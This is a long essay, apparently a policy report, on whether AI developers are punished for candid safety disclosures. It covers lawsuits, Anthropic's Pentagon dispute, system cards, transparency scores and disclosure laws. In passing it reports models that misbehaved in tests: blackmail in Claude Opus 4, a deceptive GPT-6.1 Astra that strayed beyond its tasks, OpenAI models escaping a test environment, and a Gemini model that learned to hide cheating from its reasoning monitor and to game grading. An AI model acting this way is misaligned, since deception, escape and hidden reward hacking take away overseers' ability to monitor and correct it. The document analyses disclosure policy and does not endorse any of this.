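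Staying silent would have done little to keep a company out of this lawsuit. The groups also sued Meta, although the most damaging statement they quote from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the same passage is that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" about safety and control. Several of the incidents also happened to outsiders, who could report them without a developer's help. For example, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners cite a news story that attributes its account of the Philadelphia incident to officials.

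Anthropic had little choice about the insurance warning, because US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the main risks to their business. Omitting it would have exposed the company to shareholder suits after a disaster, and managers learn from such suits to warn investors early. Altman's remark was voluntary, but it was a prediction about AI in general, made eleven years earlier. A lawyer who wanted to discourage such quotations would tell executives to stop talking about the end of the world, but would not need to change the system cards. The suit is too recent to have cost the companies much beyond lawyers' fees.

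### The dispute with the Department of War

The US government knew about the blackmail headlines of May 2025 and kept buying from Anthropic. In June it granted Claude its highest levels of cloud-security certification for unclassified information. In July the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August another agency arranged to supply Claude to all three branches of government. These facts come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of two lawsuits over what happened next. Officials had probably started work on most of these deals before the blackmail story broke, so the deals are weak evidence that the story did no harm. They do show that a very large customer with its own experts did not stop buying.

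The relationship broke down over a contract. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Part of Anthropic's reasoning was that it thought its own product, Claude, was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be disastrous. Amodei wrote to the department that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "failure modes." At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable," but said the department had many other vendors that "have never raised" them.

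Two days later Amodei publicly refused the clause. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The department made the designation formal on March 3.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had acted under two laws. On August 27 the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The court relied heavily on a four-page memo in which a senior official wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and the private negotiations had stayed polite. The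 court found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, the same official wrote "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract.

The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the cause on September 25. Two of the three judges held in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) that the department had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Their free speech argument, reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), depends on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department gave it more business through 2024 and 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article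 in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when the talks collapsed. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not address free speech.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

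The designation arose from a contract dispute, and neither court traced it to a system card or a failed safety test. Anthropic does not attribute the designation to its disclosures either. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warned in its petition that companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The case still bears on disclosure if the California court is right. By the court's account, the department tolerated Anthropic's doubts about Claude in private emails but retaliated when Amodei made the disagreement public. Another developer could conclude that it should tell an important customer about a model's weaknesses privately and tell the public nothing. In a brief to the court, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

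Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggests that a more accommodating rival would have escaped the penalty, though it would have done so by signing the contract. A developer that published every bad test result but accepted the clause would probably have kept the department's business, as Anthropic did until the negotiations failed.

### How Anthropic's explanations became evidence

The D.C. Circuit majority used Anthropic's account of its safety work against it. The judges wrote that the company "admits" to building restrictions into Claude, and they quoted its co-founder Jared Kaplan and Amodei on how it trains the model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic publicizes this training as a reason to trust Claude, but the majority took it as support for the view that Claude might refuse an order in wartime.

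Anthropic could have concealed only part of this by staying silent. The judges also noted that the restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once, and those users would have noticed without reading anything Anthropic published. The government's main example in California was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude when the model refused some prompts. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was unhappy with the result.

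The two courts also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Neither side there disputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or switch off a model it had delivered. More disclosure would have helped Anthropic here, because the restrictions might have looked less threatening if the facts about access had been clearer to everyone from the start.

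The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, made the most direct use of Anthropic's disclosures. It filed a brief in the Washington case that *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes as the only outside brief on the government's side. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

According to astral100, a blogger that identifies itself as an AI agent running on Claude, the institute's brief opens with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, compares AI to Frankenstein's monster, and then quotes Anthropic's own statements to show that the company's products are dangerous. The quotations include a passage in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card about a 15 to 20% probability that the model is conscious, and Amodei's 25% estimate of disaster. Astral100 says that the quotations are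 accurate and that the brief's author sincerely takes them at face value. This account warrants some caution because it is second-hand and astral100 is built on an Anthropic product.

astral100 thinks developers are in a trap. If they publish their doubts, opponents will use them in court, and if they don't, critics will accuse them of hiding something. This is a good description of the legal risk, but the case is a poor example of it. When the institute summarized its own brief, it stressed something else. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that private companies should not dictate the terms of war to the government, and mentions no system card. The appeals court likewise mentioned neither consciousness nor extinction when it summarized its reasons. The judges could have reached the same result if the institute had never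 quoted a word of Anthropic's research.

The brief is a real but small penalty for disclosure. A developer that said nothing would have avoided being quoted like this, but half of the quoted material was Amodei's opinion about the future, which a developer can keep to itself without withholding any test results.

astral100 recommends that developers ask how a hostile lawyer would read each risk assessment before they publish it, and suggests rewording the consciousness figure as a share of test runs. The first suggestion is sensible. The second shows how it can go wrong, since the share of runs in which a model produces a certain kind of output is a different quantity from the probability that it is conscious. A developer that rewrites its findings for safety in court may end up reporting something it did not find.

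### Customers and investors

The government's campaign cost Anthropic business. Within about a week of the president's order, agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off access to Claude, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California. Before the court blocked the measures on March 26, contractors that used Claude were also looking for ways to drop it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and billions of dollars in total sales for 2026.

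Anthropic had an incentive to call the damage severe, because it was asking a court to stop it. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it called the threat to Anthropic "relatively contained". More important, all these losses followed from the government's measures, so they can't be used to estimate what a developer loses by publishing a frank system card.

The government's reaction to Claude Mythos is a better guide, though a limited one. In April 2026, after briefing senior officials on the model, Anthropic announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by the federal court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was soon preparing rules so that agencies could use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. This happened within weeks of the president's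 order to stop using Anthropic's products. But a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows a security agency that the model could be useful, so the case is weak evidence of how the government treats a developer that admits a mistake.

Anthropic's overall sales show no sign of a crippling penalty for candor. Fortune reported that its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But growth on this scale would hide a large loss. If candor had cost Anthropic 5% of its sales, it would have lost about $900 million that quarter, and its revenue would still have risen twelvefold. Customers were buying much more AI, and many chose Claude for its abilities. Nobody knows how many more would have chosen it if they hadn't read the reports of blackmail.

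Anthropic's public offering is weak evidence for the same reason. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company raised about $81 billion on November 19 and that its shares closed 17% higher on the first day. The offering came nine days after the company told investors that a catastrophe might be uninsurable, and a week after the advocacy groups sued. Investors evidently did not think these warnings made the shares worthless. They may have dismissed them as legal boilerplate, or even been attracted by them, as people who call such warnings marketing would expect.

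Researchers who study product recalls can compare a company's share price just before and just after an announcement, adjusting for overall market movement. Nobody can do this for the Claude Opus 4 card, because Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in 2025. Researchers can do it from now on, and a few years of system cards might show whether investors punish bad results. The method would still capture only what investors expect, and a result that customers hate could have no effect on the share price if those customers have no better alternative.

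In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

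OpenAI gave up whatever the shelved model would have earned in the meantime. That loss came from its safety standard and would have been the same if OpenAI had told nobody why the model was late. A disclosure penalty would be any further loss, for example if customers lost confidence in OpenAI's other models or rivals used the news in their sales pitches. The announcement could equally have reassured customers that OpenAI was willing to hold back a bad model. The return to releases in November does not show which effect was stronger.

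Staying silent would have been unusually easy in this case, because no outsider could have caught misbehavior in a model that never left the company. Palisade could catch o3 misbehaving because OpenAI had released it. A rival in the same position could have blamed the wait on an ordinary delay, fixed the model and released it a month later under a new number, without any embarrassment. Its customers would never have learned that the earlier version had failed.

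## What silence has cost, and whether developers have said less

Several AI developers have released an important model with no system card, or with one that came weeks late, and there is little sign so far that any of them lost more than some favorable press coverage. But critics complained, and most of these developers later published something.

### Missing and late reports

In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card. Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming," but a week later Google still hadn't published it. Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that when the card came out in mid-April, an expert on AI governance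 called it "meager" and "worrisome."

PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that the release broke promises Google made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google had also promised the White House that it would publish reports on its major models. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* mentions the defense that this promise didn't require the report on release day. Even if that is right, for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

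OpenAI went further that April and published no card at all for GPT-4.1, explaining that the model "is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). A month later it opened a website, the Safety Evaluations Hub, with results for GPT-4.1 and other models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes OpenAI as calling these a "subset" of its results, so the company still chose which results to publish.

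AiNews reports that the missing card prompted outsiders to test GPT-4.1 themselves. A team led by Owain Evans found that after extra training on insecure code, the model gave more misaligned answers than the older GPT-4o did. Evans had already helped run the same kind of experiment on GPT-4o, so the team might well have tested GPT-4.1 anyway, and the developer's silence may not have led to this unfavorable result.

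The loudest complaints came in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied, without giving results, that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. Futurism reports that Boaz Barak of OpenAI also objected, noting that even the Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes such reports.

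Marks and Barak both work for xAI's competitors. A developer that publishes its faults is worse off if a rival can hide similar ones, so its staff have a reason to complain. They also know what a good card contains, which makes them useful watchdogs.

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and users found some of its faults themselves. For example, the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it had changed the model's instructions to stop this, and posted the details online. The company later began to publish system cards.

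In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of omitting an assessment it had promised. In May, OpenAI had published a policy, as California now requires, in which it committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

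OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had obeyed the law. It had assessed both models under an older policy and had given GPT-6 Astra the highest danger rating for cyberattacks. But the older policy doesn't cover loss of control, one of the four dangers in the new one, and OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July. If California proved all three violations the Midas Project alleges, it could fine OpenAI at most $3 million, a very small sum for a company of that size.

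Chinese developers have faced even fewer consequences for saying nothing. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The companies had published safety results for 31 of these models, and for only nine of them by launch day. For 813 models, the researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind, though the companies may have run tests in private. These companies had disclosed little to begin with, so a backlash against candor probably doesn't explain their silence.

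Critics also find it hard to keep attacking a company that publishes nothing. In a LessWrong discussion after Grok 4 came out, one critic admitted writing very little about xAI and Meta because they did so little on safety that there was less to write about. Another participant thought many companies' safety policies and test results were propaganda and that publishing nothing was better, although breaking a promise to publish was still bad. The first critic replied that even a poor report is informative, because a company that misreads its own tests reveals something about how it handles risk.

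The second participant ranks a silent developer above one that publishes weak evidence. In the economic models, this attitude keeps developers silent. If many readers shared it, the charge that skepticism discourages disclosure would be true of them.

### Did the criticized developers retreat?

Anthropic took more abuse over its disclosures than any other developer, but its system cards kept getting longer, from 120 pages for Claude Opus 4 to more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview less than a year later. It also continued to publish information that opponents could use against it, such as the hidden restriction in Fable 5 and the probability Claude Opus 4.6 gave, when asked, that it was conscious.

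OpenAI now reports greater risks in its system cards than it did in early 2025. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 brought no significant increase in safety risk over its existing models. In April, it judged that o3 and o4-mini did not reach its "High" risk threshold in any of the three categories it tracked. By September 2026, it was giving GPT-6 Astra the top risk rating for cyberattacks. OpenAI also publishes cards for more of its models now. In May 2026, it published one for GPT-5.5 Instant, a variant of a model that had received its own card a month earlier, and in June it published one for a preview of GPT-5.6.

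Google did better at disclosure than it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on October 13, 2026, the same day that Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the model's release. The report runs to more than 90 pages and covers outside testing for several kinds of misuse, the possibility that the model recognized tests or underperformed on purpose, and the model's tendency to cheat.

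xAI went from no card for Grok 4 to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control, and abilities that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation.

Meta's record is mixed. Its score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run by academic researchers, fell by roughly half in 2025. But Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, grades developers on their safety practices.

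Page counts are a weak measure of candor. A more capable model needs more tests, so a card can grow even as the developer becomes more selective about what to include. A developer can also bury a bad result in a long card. Some material now appears elsewhere, on websites like OpenAI's hub or in separate risk reports. Checking every card against a list of questions fixed in advance would be better. The list could include whether the card reports what score would have changed the developer's mind, and whether it gives an outside tester's findings in the tester's own words.

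A company can also publish more while weakening its commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments. Anthropic ranked first with only a C+. xAI received a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh, although it had started publishing cards.

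### A falling transparency score

Unlike page counts, the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure against a fixed list. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies scores out of 100, with one indicator for each piece of information they might disclose. The indicators cover how a company built its model, the model itself and its tests, and what happens once people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six.

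The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the first edition's 37 in 2023. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators and made several harder to meet. It also added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each. Without those two, the average would have been about 46.

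The table shows the six companies that lost points between the two editions.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | −6 | Google |
| OpenAI | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | −37 | The researchers |

Changes in transparency scores are a poor test of whether punishment for candor has made developers disclose less. If punishment for candor were driving the decline, Anthropic's score should have fallen further than most. It fell by 5 points, while Meta's fell by 29, although Meta had faced no comparable backlash over a system card. But Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scored Anthropic on Claude 4, and Anthropic had written the card for Claude Opus 4 before the backlash began, so any retreat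 would show up in later models.

Companies are also most secretive about things that have little to do with safety tests. Wan and colleagues found that they disclose the least about training data, computing power and how people use the models. Most companies publish the results of risk tests, though often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. They have good legal reasons to keep quiet about their training data, since Anthropic settled one copyright suit for $1.5 billion.

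The index's history suggests that criticism can increase disclosure. After the first edition gave companies an average score of 37, the researchers asked them to submit reports for the second. Fourteen did so, and on average they revealed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. This is weak evidence about the effects of harsher criticism, because the criticism here was mild, came with a direct request, and involved no angry customers.

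The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all placed in the middle of the 2025 table. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little to gain from a very high one. The three highest scorers, including IBM at 95, all focus on business customers, who may ask harder questions than consumers do and reward companies that answer them.

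### An accident at Google

In October 2026 Google reported a mistake that it could probably have kept private. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehavior, so they don't want a model to learn to leave its shortcuts out of it.

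The model seems to have learned to cheat without mentioning it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's full report. During training, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to cheating fell by 61%. The share of cases in which the model cheated without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

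Readers have little reason to doubt an admission like this, but Google risked little by making it. The run was small and unrelated to any model that Google sells. Google also used the mistake to support its current policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. Cheng passed the figures on as useful data without complaining about Google's conduct.

Dragan and Popa did report one fault in the product itself. In rare cases during training, Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading. They also reported that the model had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behavior.

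### What companies keep inside

Developers sometimes hold back information long before anyone writes a system card. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said the company was wary of both helping competitors and making Gemini look bad. One said the company now cared more about products than about publishing research for the public good.

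A former policy researcher at OpenAI described a similar change there, saying that approval took more and more steps and that work describing a problem without a solution was much harder to publish. A preference for problems with solutions would hold back some of the most useful warnings, because people often discover a danger before they know what to do about it. Nobody knew how to fix the blackmail behavior when Anthropic reported it. Another former OpenAI employee said that the Superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI until OpenAI disbanded it, had mostly been free to publish.

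These accounts support the premise that developers respond to the prospect of bad publicity, but they don't show that skepticism is to blame. None of these people complained that readers refused to believe good news, and DeepMind's new rules came a month before the backlash over Claude Opus 4.

Competition explains much of the same behavior. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. An AI company that saw it the same way would withhold a useful safety method whether its results were good or bad. The company might also withhold some research, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, because it is dangerous.

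The cost of testing also affects how much developers report. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it had not repeated its safety tests on a version of the model that uses more computing power, because it considered the standard version's results a good guide. OpenAI disclosed this decision even though readers might disagree with it, so fear of their reaction is an unlikely motive.

Even a clear pattern of selective disclosure would not show whether developers were acting on legal advice or out of fear of how readers would react. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit and a press officer who expects hostile headlines will both want to cut the worst results and keep the best.

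### What would settle the question

The backlash may have reduced Anthropic's disclosure even though its cards got longer, because Anthropic might have published even more without the backlash. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic disclosed 40 of the 100 facts on some fixed list before the backlash and 50 a year later, while similar developers went from 30 to 45. Anthropic's score rose by 10 points and the others' by 15, so the backlash may have reduced its disclosure by 5 points.

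A real comparison would be much less reliable than this. There are only a handful of leading developers, and if seeing how people treated Anthropic made the others more cautious, the comparison would understate the damage. Over the same period, models became far more capable and new laws began to require some reports, which could also have changed what developers disclosed. The backlash also mixed anger with disbelief, so even an accurate estimate of its effect wouldn't show how much was due to skepticism.

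An experiment could better isolate the effect of skepticism. Researchers could show the same draft finding to people who approve publications at AI companies, ask whether they would approve it, and randomly vary what they are told about the response to the company's last report. Some would read that outsiders had dismissed the report's good results, and others would read that outsiders had checked and accepted them. The experiment would measure only what these people say they would do.

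Measuring what companies do is harder, because outsiders can't see what is missing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has made this point about incidents that companies withhold. Suppose a developer has 10 incidents one year and publishes six, then has 40 the next year and publishes 12. The public sees twice as many reports and may conclude that the company has become more open, even though the share it publishes has fallen from 60% to 30%.

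A gap in the record can also have an innocent explanation. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows, which makes it harder to monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it didn't exist yet. Without access to a company's records, an outsider can't tell whether a result is missing because no test existed or because the company chose not to publish a bad one.

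## Requiring disclosure by law

One reply to the charge is that the law should require disclosure, because hostile readers may discourage developers from disclosing voluntarily. Developers then couldn't stop publishing in response to skepticism, and readers could stay as skeptical as the evidence warrants. Yudkowsky's version of the charge already allowed for this reply.

A law can penalize developers for withholding results, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter them. In the first worked example, the developer saved 8 units each time it withheld a bad result. If a regulator catches only one omission in ten, the fine has to be more than 80 units to deter the developer. The reply therefore depends on what the law covers, how likely a regulator is to notice an omission, and how large the fine is.

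### Three state laws and a European code

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The legislature found that the major developers had already begun publishing safety policies voluntarily, but that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public.

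A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

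When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

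New York and Illinois copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, which lets a new state office write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

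The EU's AI Act is binding, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. As Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*, the act presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" that bring the strictest duties if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

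| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
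| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluators in most cases |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Members of Congress have put forward three major bills that would create a federal regulator for advanced AI, but as of December 4, 2026, none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

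The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in enough to cover California's maximum penalty for one violation in less than eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue could hurt, since it would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. But developers send most of what the European code requires to the EU's AI Office, and they have to publish summaries only where these help others assess or reduce the risk. European officials may therefore learn a lot that skeptical readers never see.

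### Honest mistakes and false statements

All three states forbid a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that carefully tests its model and reports that the model can't help make a biological weapon has broken no rule if this turns out to be wrong, but it would struggle to call the statement reasonable if it had never run a test. The EU's rules are loosely similar, in that the European Commission can fine a developer for supplying incorrect information only if it did so intentionally or negligently.

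California's lawmakers added this exception while they were narrowing the bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists it alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill had also required developers to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, but lawmakers changed this to a requirement to give the state confidential summaries.

The ban on false statements could still make companies say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the argument that any remark about catastrophic risk might later look misleading, which gives a company a reason to avoid the subject. The duty to publish risk summaries limits this effect in system cards, but nothing compels an executive to give a frank interview or a researcher to write a speculative blog post.

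On the other hand, the ban should make favorable reports more believable, because a developer that risks a penalty for exaggerating is less likely to exaggerate. With a penalty of $1 million and a low chance of getting caught, this effect should be small.

The main weakness of the California law is that a developer who breaks it may not get caught. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting its risk tiers because OpenAI had publicly promised them, but an outsider has no such promise to check against when a developer leaves one bad result out of a summary.

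Illinois comes closest to solving this problem. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

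The audit covers compliance, so a developer could pass with a dangerous model. But the auditor also checks whether the developer has followed the ban on misleading statements, which means comparing what it told the public with the evidence it kept. Ordinary readers can't make that comparison. The auditor doesn't check the part of the act that contains the duty to report incidents, but does check whether the developer has a process for identifying incidents.

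Developers have until 2028 to find auditors, and good ones may be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal audits.

### A reason not to look

A duty to publish what a company knows can give it a reason not to find out. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed this in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). They considered a seller that doesn't know how good its product is but can test it, and buyers who can't see whether it has tested.

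Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 70% chance of being safe. Customers will pay 100 units for a model they know is safe, 40 for one they know is unsafe, and 82 for an untested one (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40). A thorough test costs the developer 2 units. If the developer publishes a failed result, it loses another 20 from lawsuits and bad publicity.

If developers have no duty to publish, suspicious customers assume that a silent developer has tested its model and is hiding a failure, so they pay it only 40 units. The developer does much better to run the test, publish a pass and stay silent about a failure, which earns it an average of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 − 2 = 80 units. Customers learn the truth either way, because they correctly take silence as a failure.

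Now suppose the law makes the developer publish the result of any test it runs, and everybody obeys. A developer that publishes nothing must not have tested, so customers pay it the untested price of 82. A developer that tests earns an average of 82 − 2 − 0.3 × 20 = 74. That is less than 82, so the developer skips the test, and nobody finds out whether the model is safe.

The duty to publish makes the developer more believable when it says "we didn't test for that." Without the duty, skeptical customers would suspect a cover story and punish the developer. In this example, a duty to publish works worse than distrust alone.

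The result depends on customers being sure that a silent developer has tested. As Dye's model showed, they often can't be, and without a disclosure law the developer can then hide some bad results. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that, for any given amount of testing, consumers do better if firms have to disclose what they know. But firms test more when they can keep quiet about bad results, so consumers may do better overall without a disclosure requirement.

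Polinsky and Shavell also found that the choice between the two rules makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. Such a firm gains nothing by keeping a danger from customers, because it will pay for the harm anyway. This finding offers little reassurance about AI catastrophes, because no developer could pay for all the harm one would cause.

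In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell explained why less testing isn't always a loss. A seller that can hide bad news may investigate too much, because it can use good news to raise its price and keep bad news from lowering it. Money spent on finding information is wasted if the information only changes who gets a better deal. But buyers will pay more for a product when the information helps them use it well, so even a seller with a duty to disclose has a good reason to investigate.

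That argument assumes the buyer and seller bear all the consequences. A dangerous AI model can harm people who never bought it, and the price its customers pay doesn't reflect what a safety test is worth to those people. Without a further rule, a developer with a duty to disclose will probably test too little.

A duty to disclose discourages testing less when the developer can fix the faults it finds. Suppose the developer in the example can repair an unsafe model for 15 units and then sell it for 100. Even if publishing the original failure loses it 20 units, testing earns it an average of 100 − 2 − 0.3 × (15 + 20) = 87.5, compared with 82 if it doesn't test. The duty therefore mainly discourages tests for faults that nobody knows how to repair, such as the blackmail behavior in Claude Opus 4 when Anthropic reported it.

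### Adding a duty to test

Lawmakers can remove the excuse by requiring developers to run the test as well as disclose the result. In the example, the developer loses 8 units by testing an unfixable model, so a fine of more than 8 units for skipping the test would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. If each unit is worth $1 million, the fine would have to exceed $8 million, which is more than California's maximum penalty.

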